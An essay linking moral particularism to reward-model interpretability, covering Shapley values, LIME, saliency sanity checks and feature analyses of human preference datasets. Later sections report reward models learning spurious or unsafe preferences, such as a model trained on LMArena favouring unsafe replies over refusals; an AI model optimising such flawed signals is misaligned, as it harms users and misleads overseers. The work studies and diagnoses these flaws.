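Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with a case in which each new piece of descriptive information changes our verdict. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that this was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and judge that it was right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again.

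One short rule fits all three stages: do whatever leads to the fewest deaths, and if no lives are at stake, keep your promises. This rule permits a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, which most people think is wrong, so it needs a further clause. The generalist expects that the clauses will eventually come to an end, and gives a reason:

1. People learn words like "right" and "cruel" from a finite number of cases.
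2. They go on to apply these words to new cases, and other competent speakers largely agree with them.
3. They could not do this unless the cases had something in common that they had picked up.
4. What they pick up must be a descriptive pattern, because a word applies to a thing only because of what the thing is like.
5. So the things an evaluative word covers do share a descriptive pattern.

In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2013) discusses the fourth premise, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith regard as a platitude about words in general, and concludes that it gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

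A counting argument supports the third premise. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible cases. Each can be permissible or impermissible, so there are 2^1,048,576 ways to classify them all. Rules shorter than a million binary digits can pick out fewer than one in 2^48,576 of these classifications, so almost none of them have a short description. But nobody could learn a classification chosen at random, because nobody could infer the other verdicts from the verdicts on familiar cases. The classifications people do learn must be very unusual ones, with some regularity that connects old cases to new ones.

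However, the regularity may be learnable and still be too long to state. A judge might remember 10,000 cases and give each new case the verdict of the most similar one. To state this judge's rule in full, we might have to list all 10,000 cases and explain how the judge measures similarity. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) calls a standard surveyable if it has a limited length and complexity. The argument from learning supports the existence of a pattern, but not of a surveyable one. As Väyrynen notes, though, a pattern too complex for anyone to express is still a pattern, so this does little to support strong shapelessness.

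McDowell's followers can reply instead that the pattern is visible only to people who share the interest behind the word. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, compare reasons to tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no concept of purpose, so a physicist using only its concepts would see no sense in grouping them. Someone who wants to open a tin sees at once what they have in common. Similarly, people who care about suffering may see what kicking a dog and forgetting an invitation have in common, while someone who doesn't care sees no pattern.

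Whether this reply works depends on what counts as descriptive. McNaughton and Rawling explain how Frank Jackson builds a descriptive equivalent of "right". He takes every possible right act, describes each one completely, and joins the descriptions with "or". If rightness supervenes on descriptive features, this list covers all right acts and nothing else. The list may be infinite, so nobody could learn "right" from it. Jackson accepts that in practice we may need ethical words to capture what the items have in common, but he counts these similarities as descriptive, even when they stand out only because of how people who use ethical words relate to them.

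On Jackson's view, "similar in the eyes of people who care about suffering" is a descriptive pattern, so the argument from learning succeeds. McDowell's followers would reply that this phrase describes the people who can see the pattern but leaves out the pattern itself. Much of this disagreement seems to be about what "descriptive" means. Both sides can agree that a person may need evaluative words to say what the cases share.

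### Guarini's neural networks

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith asked how a particularist could explain moral learning, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might offer a model, since a network could perhaps learn from examples and extend what it learned to new cases without using any general principles. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested the suggestion with simulations. He found that a network might be able to classify non-trivial cases without principles, but that reclassifying cases was more of a problem. In related work he concluded that particularists may have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of moral principle.

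People often reclassify a case after comparing it with another. In a thought experiment by Judith Thomson, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you leave. Some people who think you may leave also think that abortion after rape is wrong. If they come to see the two cases as alike, they have to change one verdict or find a difference that matters. They have to ask whether the difference between killing and letting die matters here, and also whether it matters in other cases, which is already a question about something like a principle.

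*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a later network that shows in more detail what such a system can learn. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases include motives or consequences, such as "to make money" or "the lives of many innocents are saved". The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, and Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. It takes in one phrase at a time, and 24 further units carry the state of the hidden units over to the next phrase, so the network builds up a representation of the whole case.

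Guarini then examined the hidden units for 326 training and test cases. Along the direction in which the cases varied most, the permissible ones fell on one side of zero and the impermissible ones on the other. In one impermissible case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this case as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to do, but the pattern in its hidden units was closer to the permissible group, on a measure that allows for how widely each group is spread. Many of the permissible cases included the same motive and consequences.

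Guarini interprets this using a contributory standard, a principle on which a feature counts for or against an act but can be outweighed. Freedom from the burden moved the case towards the permissible group, but the killing outweighed it in the final output. If this is right, Dancy's example partly counts against his view, because a network without written principles can still behave as if certain features regularly count one way. Guarini also stresses that the network cannot state or offer these reasons.

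The experiment is too small to decide the dispute. Guarini chose the labels himself, and some of them followed a simple scheme. When the only result was freedom from an imposed burden, he labelled allowing someone to die permissible and killing impermissible, so the regular contributions found in the network are unsurprising. The input phrases "innocents", "imposed burden" and "invasion of privacy" also contain evaluations, which means that part of the moral judgement had been made before the network received them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same classification is possible from a neutral description of what Jack and Jill did.

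### What a successful learned evaluator would show

A modern reward model is a better test because it works from the text itself. Suppose one agreed with careful human judges on every new pair of answers they gave it. This would show that some function of the text fits their verdicts, at least for answers like the ones they tested. We could also write the function down. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes, and none of the weights is evaluative.

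Such a model would challenge an argument for shapelessness that Roberts gave in 2011, in a passage that Väyrynen quotes. She argued that if a non-evaluative classification matched an evaluative concept, an outsider could learn to copy the insiders' use of the concept without engaging with their evaluations. She found it implausible that an outsider could do this. A successful reward model looks like such an outsider, but it begins as a language model that has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, much of it praise, blame and argument about both. If it picked up the insiders' way of grouping things from that writing, it isn't much of an outsider.

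The model's 16 gigabytes would not give us a short description. One might still exist, just as a long computer program can turn out to do something simple, or there might be none. The model could be accurate in either case.

Sibley imagines a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from things that other people call delicate. He often says the right thing, but a slight change in an object can make his rules give the wrong answer, and if someone falsely tells him that an object is delicate and gives a reason, he cannot tell. A reward model with an excellent record might be like him, or it might respond to what people of taste respond to. Changing the objects slightly is a much better way to find out which than counting correct answers.

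A short rule can also predict a model's judgements without telling us much about the concept. If a reward model scores answers only by whether they contain a list, "has a list" describes its preferences completely. This would not be evidence against Sibley or McDowell, because nobody thinks that a good answer is simply one with a list.

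## Dividing a score among the parts of the input

Most reward models respond to many attributes at once, and a developer may want to know how much each one added to a particular score. Attribution methods give each word or attribute a number, and the numbers usually add up to the score or to its difference from a reference point. Researchers can also divide a score among the model's internal features. Even correctly calculated numbers can mislead, because people often take them as predictions of how the score would change if the answer changed.

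### Shapley values

Suppose that a reward model looks only at whether an answer is correct (C), contains a list (L) and is polite (P). Each letter stands for 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if not, and the score is

r = 2C + L + CL + 2.2P.

The term CL is a bonus of 1 for answers that are both correct and in list form. A correct answer with a list and no politeness scores 4, while a wrong answer with neither a list nor politeness scores 0. To divide the gap of 4, we can turn the second answer into the first one step at a time. If we make it correct first, the score rises by 2. If we add the list first, correctness then adds 3, because the answer now also earns the bonus. The Shapley value of correctness is its average contribution over the possible orders, which is 2.5. The list adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. Politeness has a value of 0 because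 neither answer is polite.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. If there are M attributes and v(S) is the score when only the attributes in the set S are present, attribute i gets

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three attributes require only eight scores, but a response of 100 words would require 2^100, or about 10^30, so software estimates the values from a sample.

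Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply Shapley values to a wide range of models under the name SHAP. They prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares and a starting value must add up to the score. An absent attribute must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an attribute contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall.

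The proof doesn't specify what score to use when an attribute or word is "absent", and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses how much depends on this choice. One could delete a word, replace it with a blank, or average over the words that might have stood there. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the average score given the features that are present. To make this easier to compute, people often assume that features vary independently. For text, that can mean averaging over lists without line breaks and other responses that nobody would write.

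Now compare r with a second reward model, r' = 2.5C + 1.5L + 2.2P, which has no bonus.

| Answer | r | r' |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with list, not polite | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correct, no list, not polite | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, no list, polite | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, no list, not polite | 0 | 0 |

For the answer in the first row, correctness gets 2.5 and the list gets 1.5 under both models. But r scores a polite wrong answer above a plain correct one, 2.2 to 2.0, while r' scores the correct one higher, 2.5 to 2.2. A developer who trained a chatbot on r could get one that gives polite wrong answers, and the explanation of the first answer's score would be the same as for r'.

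Changing the reference point doesn't remove the problem. If we average over answers that have each attribute independently half the time, correctness gets a share of 1.375 in r and 1.25 in r', which distinguishes the two models. But a third model, 2.75C + 1.75L + 2.2P − 0.5, now matches r on every share and still prefers the plain correct answer. Explaining more answers helps more. With the original reference point, explaining the plain correct answer in the second row gives correctness a share of 2.0 in r and 2.5 in r', which also distinguishes them.

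### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which approximates a model near one example. For a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each resulting copy, and fits a weighted sum of the remaining words to the results. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit, and a limit on the number of words keeps the explanation short.

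Suppose we treat C and L as the things to delete from the correct answer with a list, and each deletion halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting sum for r then gives correctness 2.67 and the list 1.67, with a constant of −0.44. These add up to 3.89, but the actual score is 4. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights can break their conditions in this way, and derive other weights that make the same procedure produce Shapley values.

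LIME can still be very useful for finding mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on new posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier would probably do much worse on posts from other sources.

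Ribeiro and colleagues also describe what LIME can miss. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch of the photograph explains the label. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the example, a weighted sum may not describe it well. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the model's outputs on the damaged copies and reporting this alongside the explanation.

### Heatmaps

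For images, researchers usually display the shares as a heatmap. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel. Other methods pass the score backwards through the network and divide it at every layer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied this second kind of heatmap to an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses. For some photographs, the map was brightest on a source tag, a small watermark in the corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier found one. The heatmap drew attention to the watermark, but the edited pictures are stronger evidence that the classifier relied on it.

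A heatmap can also look convincing when it has little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which should greatly change any map that reflects what a network has learned. Plain gradient maps did change greatly, but maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. They still traced the outlines of the objects, so those outlines must have come mostly from the picture.

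Even a map that passes this check may explain little. *Signal or noise?* examines networks that classify heart recordings. When a network was retrained with a different random seed, it performed about equally well, but the average correlation between its maps and the old ones was only 0.52. Maps also show which part of the input matters, but not which property of that part. If a bright patch covers the T-wave, a bump in the heartbeat trace, the network could be responding to its height, shape or timing. Similarly, a high share for "102" in the answer to "What is 17 times 6?" doesn't show whether the reward model checks the multiplication or just favours answers with digits.

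Correlated features make retraining harder to interpret. If most lists come with line breaks, one training run may produce a model that relies on lists and another an equally accurate model that relies on line breaks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, in such cases, no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. This makes it hard to say which features matter for a task, but it is less of a problem for a developer who wants to explain one finished reward model.

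A feature can get a large share even if it carries no information about the outcome on its own. For example, a model might predict a cat's weight from two readings, the weight of the cat in a basket and the weight of the empty basket. The model has to subtract the basket's weight, so an attribution method will give that feature credit, even though heavier baskets don't tend to hold heavier cats. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods among those that behave this way, and treats this as a fault. It is a fault if people take the shares to show which features are associated with the outcome, but not if they want to know what the model relies on.

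### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general counterpart to the problem with r and r'. The paper examines what someone can learn from the shares about how a model's output would change if one feature of an example moved slightly up or down. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" means that the shares add up to the difference between the score and the average score over some set of baseline examples. "Linear" means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the example.

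The theorem needs some further conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the example. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would also work for features with more than a few separate values.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the small range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour in question inside that range, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition.

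Under these conditions, for any two behaviours, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls", no test that uses only the shares can tell them apart better than a coin toss in the worst case. The test's chance of recognising the first behaviour and its chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

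To see why, suppose a model scores responses by length alone, giving 0 to the 50-word baseline and 1 to a 200-word response. Completeness requires length's share to be exactly 1. The share is the same whether the score rises steadily with length or peaks at 150 words and is already falling at 200, so a writer can't use it to decide whether to add a sentence. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with more features, any local behaviour can occur with any share, because one can always adjust the model elsewhere.

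A share of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the score. Suppose that a list adds 1 to a wrong answer's score and subtracts 1 from a correct answer's. In a correct answer with a list, these effects average out to a share of 0, although deleting the list would raise the score by 1. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

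The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP could still work well on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 test examples, and measured how the output changed when they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether a higher feature value would raise the output and at identifying which features the network responded to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

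The theorem doesn't directly cover attributes that are simply present or absent, as C is in the example and words usually are. But the example of r and r' shows that such attributes have a similar problem. Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input, running the model again and looking at the score, as researchers do when they rewrite responses. This works for both kinds of attribute, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change matters, without false alarms.

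### Word scores for a reward model

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a reward model for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons between chatbot replies, which has 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. They compared ten language models, first with the text alone and then with four added attributes (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt). Adding all four raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.84 and its accuracy on pairs from 72% to 83%. Adding a single attribute raised AUC to 0.80 for toxicity, 0.79 for similarity, 0.77 for length and 0.76 for refusal.

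These gains are surprisingly large, because preferred and rejected replies hardly differ on some of these attributes. Preferred replies average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of each group count as refusals. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the attributes help in combination with each other and with the text. An increase in accuracy doesn't show what produced a particular score, so they also calculated individual words' shares of the score.

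In Oprea and Bâra's main example, a user says that getting drunk feels good. The preferred reply suggests deep breaths and mindfulness, and the rejected one expresses gladness that the user enjoys drinking. SHAP gives "alcohol" +0.72 in the preferred reply and +0.14 in the rejected one. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to how a reply frames alcohol, not just to the word. The numbers are consistent with this but don't identify the framing. "Using" gets exactly the same share as "mindfulness", and "deep" the same as "breaths", probably because the software scored each phrase as a unit and split the credit equally, in which case the share for "using" can't be interpreted on its own.

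Their second example is less convincing. The preferred reply suggests tricking a gullible person out of a wallet or phone, and the rejected reply suggests filling a pupil's locker with dog poop. LIME gives negative weights to all ten listed words in each reply. Oprea and Bâra infer that the model penalises open humiliation more than hidden deception. But the largest penalty, −0.0035, is for "gullible" in the preferred reply, and the listed weights add up to about the same total in both replies, roughly −0.012 or −0.013, so they cannot explain the preference. Oprea and Bâra did not delete or replace any of these words to check whether the scores changed as the weights suggest, and two pairs are far too few to describe what the model prefers in general.

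### Passages from human-rights cases

A list of passages may be easier to judge than a list of word scores, because a specialist can read the passages and say whether they support the verdict. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a classifier on a balanced set of 3,146 cases to predict whether the court found a violation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77.

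They then extracted passages in two ways. MaRC searches for short stretches of text that keep the classifier's confidence high on their own and whose removal lowers it. ISR tries seven ways of scoring words, including LIME and random scores, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. On a scale where higher is better, MaRC's passages scored 0.61 for preserving the classifier's confidence and 0.78 for reducing it when removed. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and random scoring 0.25 and 0.45. MaRC's lead is not very surprising, since it searches for passages that do well on nearly the same measures. When Namazov and colleagues measured the classifier's performance with only the passages, simple attention weights from inside the network did best, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.58 for MaRC.

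For the human test, one legal expert read the facts of ten cases and marked the passages that supported the court's finding of a violation. Half the cases concerned the right to a fair trial, and half the right to private and family life. A second expert, who didn't know the cases, saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. Nine of the ten sets from ISR met neither criterion, as did seven of the ten from MaRC. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", or a date cut off from its sentence. The first expert had chosen fewer and longer passages, often whole paragraphs, totalling 3,959 tokens compared with MaRC's 5,183. Namazov and colleagues report that the expert's passages were far more sufficient.

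The classifier may reach its verdicts for bad reasons, since a classifier can get many cases right by picking up on wording that has no legal importance. But the passages may also be a poor guide to what it relies on. A case with passages removed, or one reduced to fragments, is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may shift the classifier's confidence. This would help explain why even random passages scored 0.45 when removed. A network might also combine weak signals from scattered words, whereas a lawyer needs whole sentences to follow an argument. The second expert's judgement therefore shows that the passages would not justify the outcome to a reader, but it doesn't show what the classifier depends on. One expert and ten cases are too few to establish the failure rate, although another lawyer is unlikely to be persuaded by "stated that, based".

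## Features that predict which response is preferred

Explaining a handful of scores cannot show what a model or a group of people prefers in general, so researchers look for features that winning responses tend to share across thousands of comparisons. This requires only the responses and the labels, not a reward model. But a feature can predict the labels even if no annotator cared about it and no model relies on it.

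### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets this way, including HH-RLHF, upvotes on Reddit comments, and votes from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. In two others, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators talked with chatbots about their values. The researchers first removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may dominate the choice there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The method therefore has little chance of detecting a preference for correct answers, however strong it is.

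They then trained a separate SAE on each dataset's embedding differences. Each SAE has 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when B does. Larger SAEs, with up to 128 features, did not predict the labels any better and contained more near-duplicates, but they also contained more distinct features. On Community Alignment, the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72, so 32 features do not cover all the ways responses differ.

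The SAE is not given the labels, so its features show what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences in a dataset that annotators could react to. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer secular or traditional views. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, but the PRISM responses came from 21 models, while for Community Alignment one model wrote four responses with diverse values. The PRISM features are mostly about style, tone and whether the chatbot engages with the question, while the Community Alignment features are more about content, such as whether an answer brings up environmental issues.

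A language model then names each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature is especially strong. The model does this five times with different pairs, and the researchers keep the description that does best in the check on 300 held-out pairs. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass this check. When the researchers replace the SAE with principal components, the directions along which the embedding differences vary most, only 4.9 of 32 pass.

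With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18 with the feature to pass. The average over all features was 0.33. A name can therefore be much better than a random one and still leave out most of what makes the feature active.

The labels come in at the last step. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the annotators chose, and the researchers estimate it with a logistic regression:

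P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from seeming predictive just because longer responses win more often. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the difference in win rate between responses with more of the feature and responses with less, with ℓ held fixed.

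### What the labels reward

On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. The pairs with the highest values for this feature typically contain a correct refusal of a toxic request and an alternative that is often unsafe, and voters overwhelmingly chose the alternative. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. Many developers mix the two datasets, and so train their reward models on labels that partly contradict each other.

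Movva and colleagues found similar conflicts when they had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF. People also disagree within a dataset. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

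Each of these estimates comes from a regression with one feature and length, so it also includes the effects of anything else that tends to occur with that feature. Markdown formatting is associated with a 19-point higher win rate on LMArena, but some of that could be due to stronger chatbots using more headings and lists. Movva and colleagues tested an alternative explanation in one case. Avoiding sexual content is associated with a 14-point lower win rate on LMArena, and this remained true after they controlled for refusals.

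### How the 67% comes about

The results for individual datasets confirm that the 67% is an average of separate ratios. The last column below divides the features' gain over 0.5 by the reward model's.

| Dataset | SAE features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
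| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The mean of the five shares is 67%. Dividing the average gains instead gives 65%, because this method gives more weight to HH-RLHF and Reddit, where the reward model gains most. That difference is small compared with the spread between datasets. A developer who used 67% as a rule of thumb would be badly wrong about HH-RLHF.

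The third column shows where predictive information is lost. A simple classifier that uses all 1,536 numbers in the embeddings recovers an average of 77% of the reward model's gain. So about 23 of the 33 missing percentage points are lost before the SAE is applied, and the SAE loses the other 10. On HH-RLHF, the full embeddings recover only about half of the gain. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from information about how a response fits its prompt, which the embedding of the response alone may not contain. When they added terms that combine the prompt and the response, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

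These predictions also use the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. Someone who marked each pair by hand using only the 32 descriptions would probably do worse, because many of the descriptions fit loosely. The 67% is therefore probably an upper estimate of how well the descriptions predict the labels.

### Starting from reasons

An SAE picks up whatever differences recur between responses, including ones that nobody cares about. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts instead with possible reasons for a choice. In its example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes rather than names early in the alphabet, but a standard Bradley-Terry model has no built-in information about which reason is more plausible. If each option has an embedding of 4,096 numbers and a person makes 20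 choices, countless sets of weights will normally fit those choices perfectly.

The method uses a language model's common sense to narrow these down:

1. The researchers draw 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. The language model writes five reasons for choosing each option, in general terms that could apply to other pairs.
3. It groups the reasons into about 50 themes and turns the main ones into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends.
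4. It compares options on one dimension at a time, with about 30 comparisons per option, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into scores.
5. A linear regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

One of the resulting dimensions for moral dilemmas is privacy, which ranges from sharing personal experiences publicly to keeping personal matters private. The dimensions for films include emotional depth and action intensity, and those for chatbot responses include conciseness, structure and clarity.

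Some of these names are themselves evaluative. The first dimension for moral dilemmas is "moral integrity", and actions at its high end fit closely with personal ethics and honesty. Participants in the later experiment chose which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. Explaining such a choice by the action's moral integrity comes close to saying that they found it more ethical because it was more ethical. If Roberts is right about thick concepts, we should expect this from a list of reasons that people find natural. A dimension such as "action intensity" is much easier to describe without praise or blame.

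Researchers can also learn the dimensions first and name them afterwards. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learned a small set of scoring functions from many users' choices, with each user's reward a weighted sum of them. They then named each function by having GPT-4 describe the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. The users were simulated, each with two known traits from a fixed set, so the researchers could compare the names with the actual traits. The names matched several of these traits, such as formality and conciseness.

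Their mathematics also shows why we should be cautious about names found this way. We can replace the scoring functions with suitable mixtures of themselves, and adjust every user's weights to match, without changing any predictions. For example, a model with one function for length and another for formality makes the same predictions as a model with functions for "long and formal" and "long and informal". We therefore cannot tell from users' choices alone which pair of names is right. Shenfeld and colleagues get a definite answer only because their procedure adds conditions, such as sorting the directions by how much variation they explain.

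### What 15% of the variance means

The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas cover 15% of the variance between options, and the ten for films cover about the same. The fifteen for chatbot responses cover only 6%. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these figures by subtracting the embeddings of randomly paired options and measuring how much of the variation in the differences lies along the named dimensions. They used no human choices, so the figures don't show how much of people's preferences the dimensions explain.

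The two shares can be very different. Suppose that film embeddings vary mostly with the country and decade of production, but viewers care only about how funny a film is. A single humour dimension might account for 2% of the variance and predict nearly all of the viewers' choices, while dimensions for country and decade account for half the variance and predict none of them. The 6% for chatbot responses shows that the responses differ in many ways that the fifteen names don't describe, but it doesn't show whether anyone cares about those differences.

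For moral dilemmas, the best possible ten directions would cover about 26% of the variance, and the named directions reach 58% of that maximum. For chatbot responses, the best fifteen would cover about 43%, and the named directions reach only 14% of that maximum.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether the named dimensions help predict people's choices. They recruited 450 people for moral dilemmas and 449 for films, and each person made 20 choices. For about a third of the participants, the researchers fitted one model to the person's choices using the named dimensions and another using ten random directions, then tested both on choices left out of the fitting. The models using the named dimensions were more accurate by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

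Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because ten of them in a 4,096-dimensional space cover on average only about 0.24% of the variance. Principal components are a much stronger baseline, because they cover as much variance as ten directions can. The named dimensions predicted better than principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. So it seems that a developer can restrict a model of this kind to named dimensions and lose little or no accuracy. But since unnamed directions predict film choices about as well, this accuracy is not in itself evidence that people choose films for the named reasons. The dilemma result is slightly better evidence, since there the named dimensions seem to capture something that matters to people's choices, not just variation in the embeddings.

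### Asking people whether the features are right

Another way to test the features is to compare them with what people say about their choices. Movva and colleagues did this with the annotators' written reasons, which matched active features more often than inactive ones (60.4% against 33.3%). This shows that the features describe real differences that people notice. It is weaker evidence that these differences decided their choices, partly because people can be wrong about their own reasons. Also, an active feature by definition distinguishes the two responses, so annotators who describe the response they chose will often mention one, whatever decided their choice. In one of the matches, the annotator only notes that the response "continues to describe the social nature of the area", and the feature is an emphasis on community.

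Wojtowicz and colleagues went further and let people correct the model. In the remaining groups, each participant saw three statements after every choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Some participants could affirm or remove each statement, and others could change its strength on a five-step scale. The model then chose the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log σ((2y − 1) u·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

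The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss over the person's choices, where u is the difference between the two options on the named dimensions and y is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The second term keeps the weights small. The third, with strength μ, pulls them towards θ̄, the weights that the person's corrections suggest. The comparison version used μ = 0, so the corrections had no effect.

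| Group | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The last column shows the average answer when participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one from each version of the model. Positive numbers favour the version that used the corrections. In the third row, participants clearly preferred the summary from that version. They also rated its prediction for a new pair of films as more accurate, although the corrections had not made it better at predicting their choices.

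Liking and accuracy are probably less closely related than this table suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose μ and λ afterwards to get good accuracy, but participants saw summaries from a version with fixed settings. With those settings, the accuracy gains for films were an insignificant 0.1 and 0.5 points. Both groups of film viewers therefore preferred summaries from a model that was not measurably more accurate.

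Participants may have liked these summaries because they recognised their own corrections in them. Or the corrections may have contained true information about their tastes that 20 choices between films were too few to confirm. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that people's approval of a list of named preferences is a poor substitute for testing its predictions.

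### From the labels to a model

A reward model may learn to rely on a feature that predicts its training labels very well, whether or not that feature influenced the annotators. Movva and colleagues make this point about their own features, and it is why they worry about the sustainability feature in Community Alignment. A model could learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions the environment, even when the user asked about it. But it might instead learn another feature that usually occurs in the same responses, or learn neither.

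One of their experiments comes closer to testing a model. They trained a reward model on LMArena and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It picked the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. They then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 training pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, a gain of about 37 percentage points (the paper writes "37%"). Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark did not change significantly.

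Because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect, the experiment shows that the labels on those pairs were largely responsible for the model's unsafe preferences, and that the feature is useful for finding those pairs. It doesn't show whether the retrained model learned to recognise harmful content or simply rewards responses that begin with an apology.

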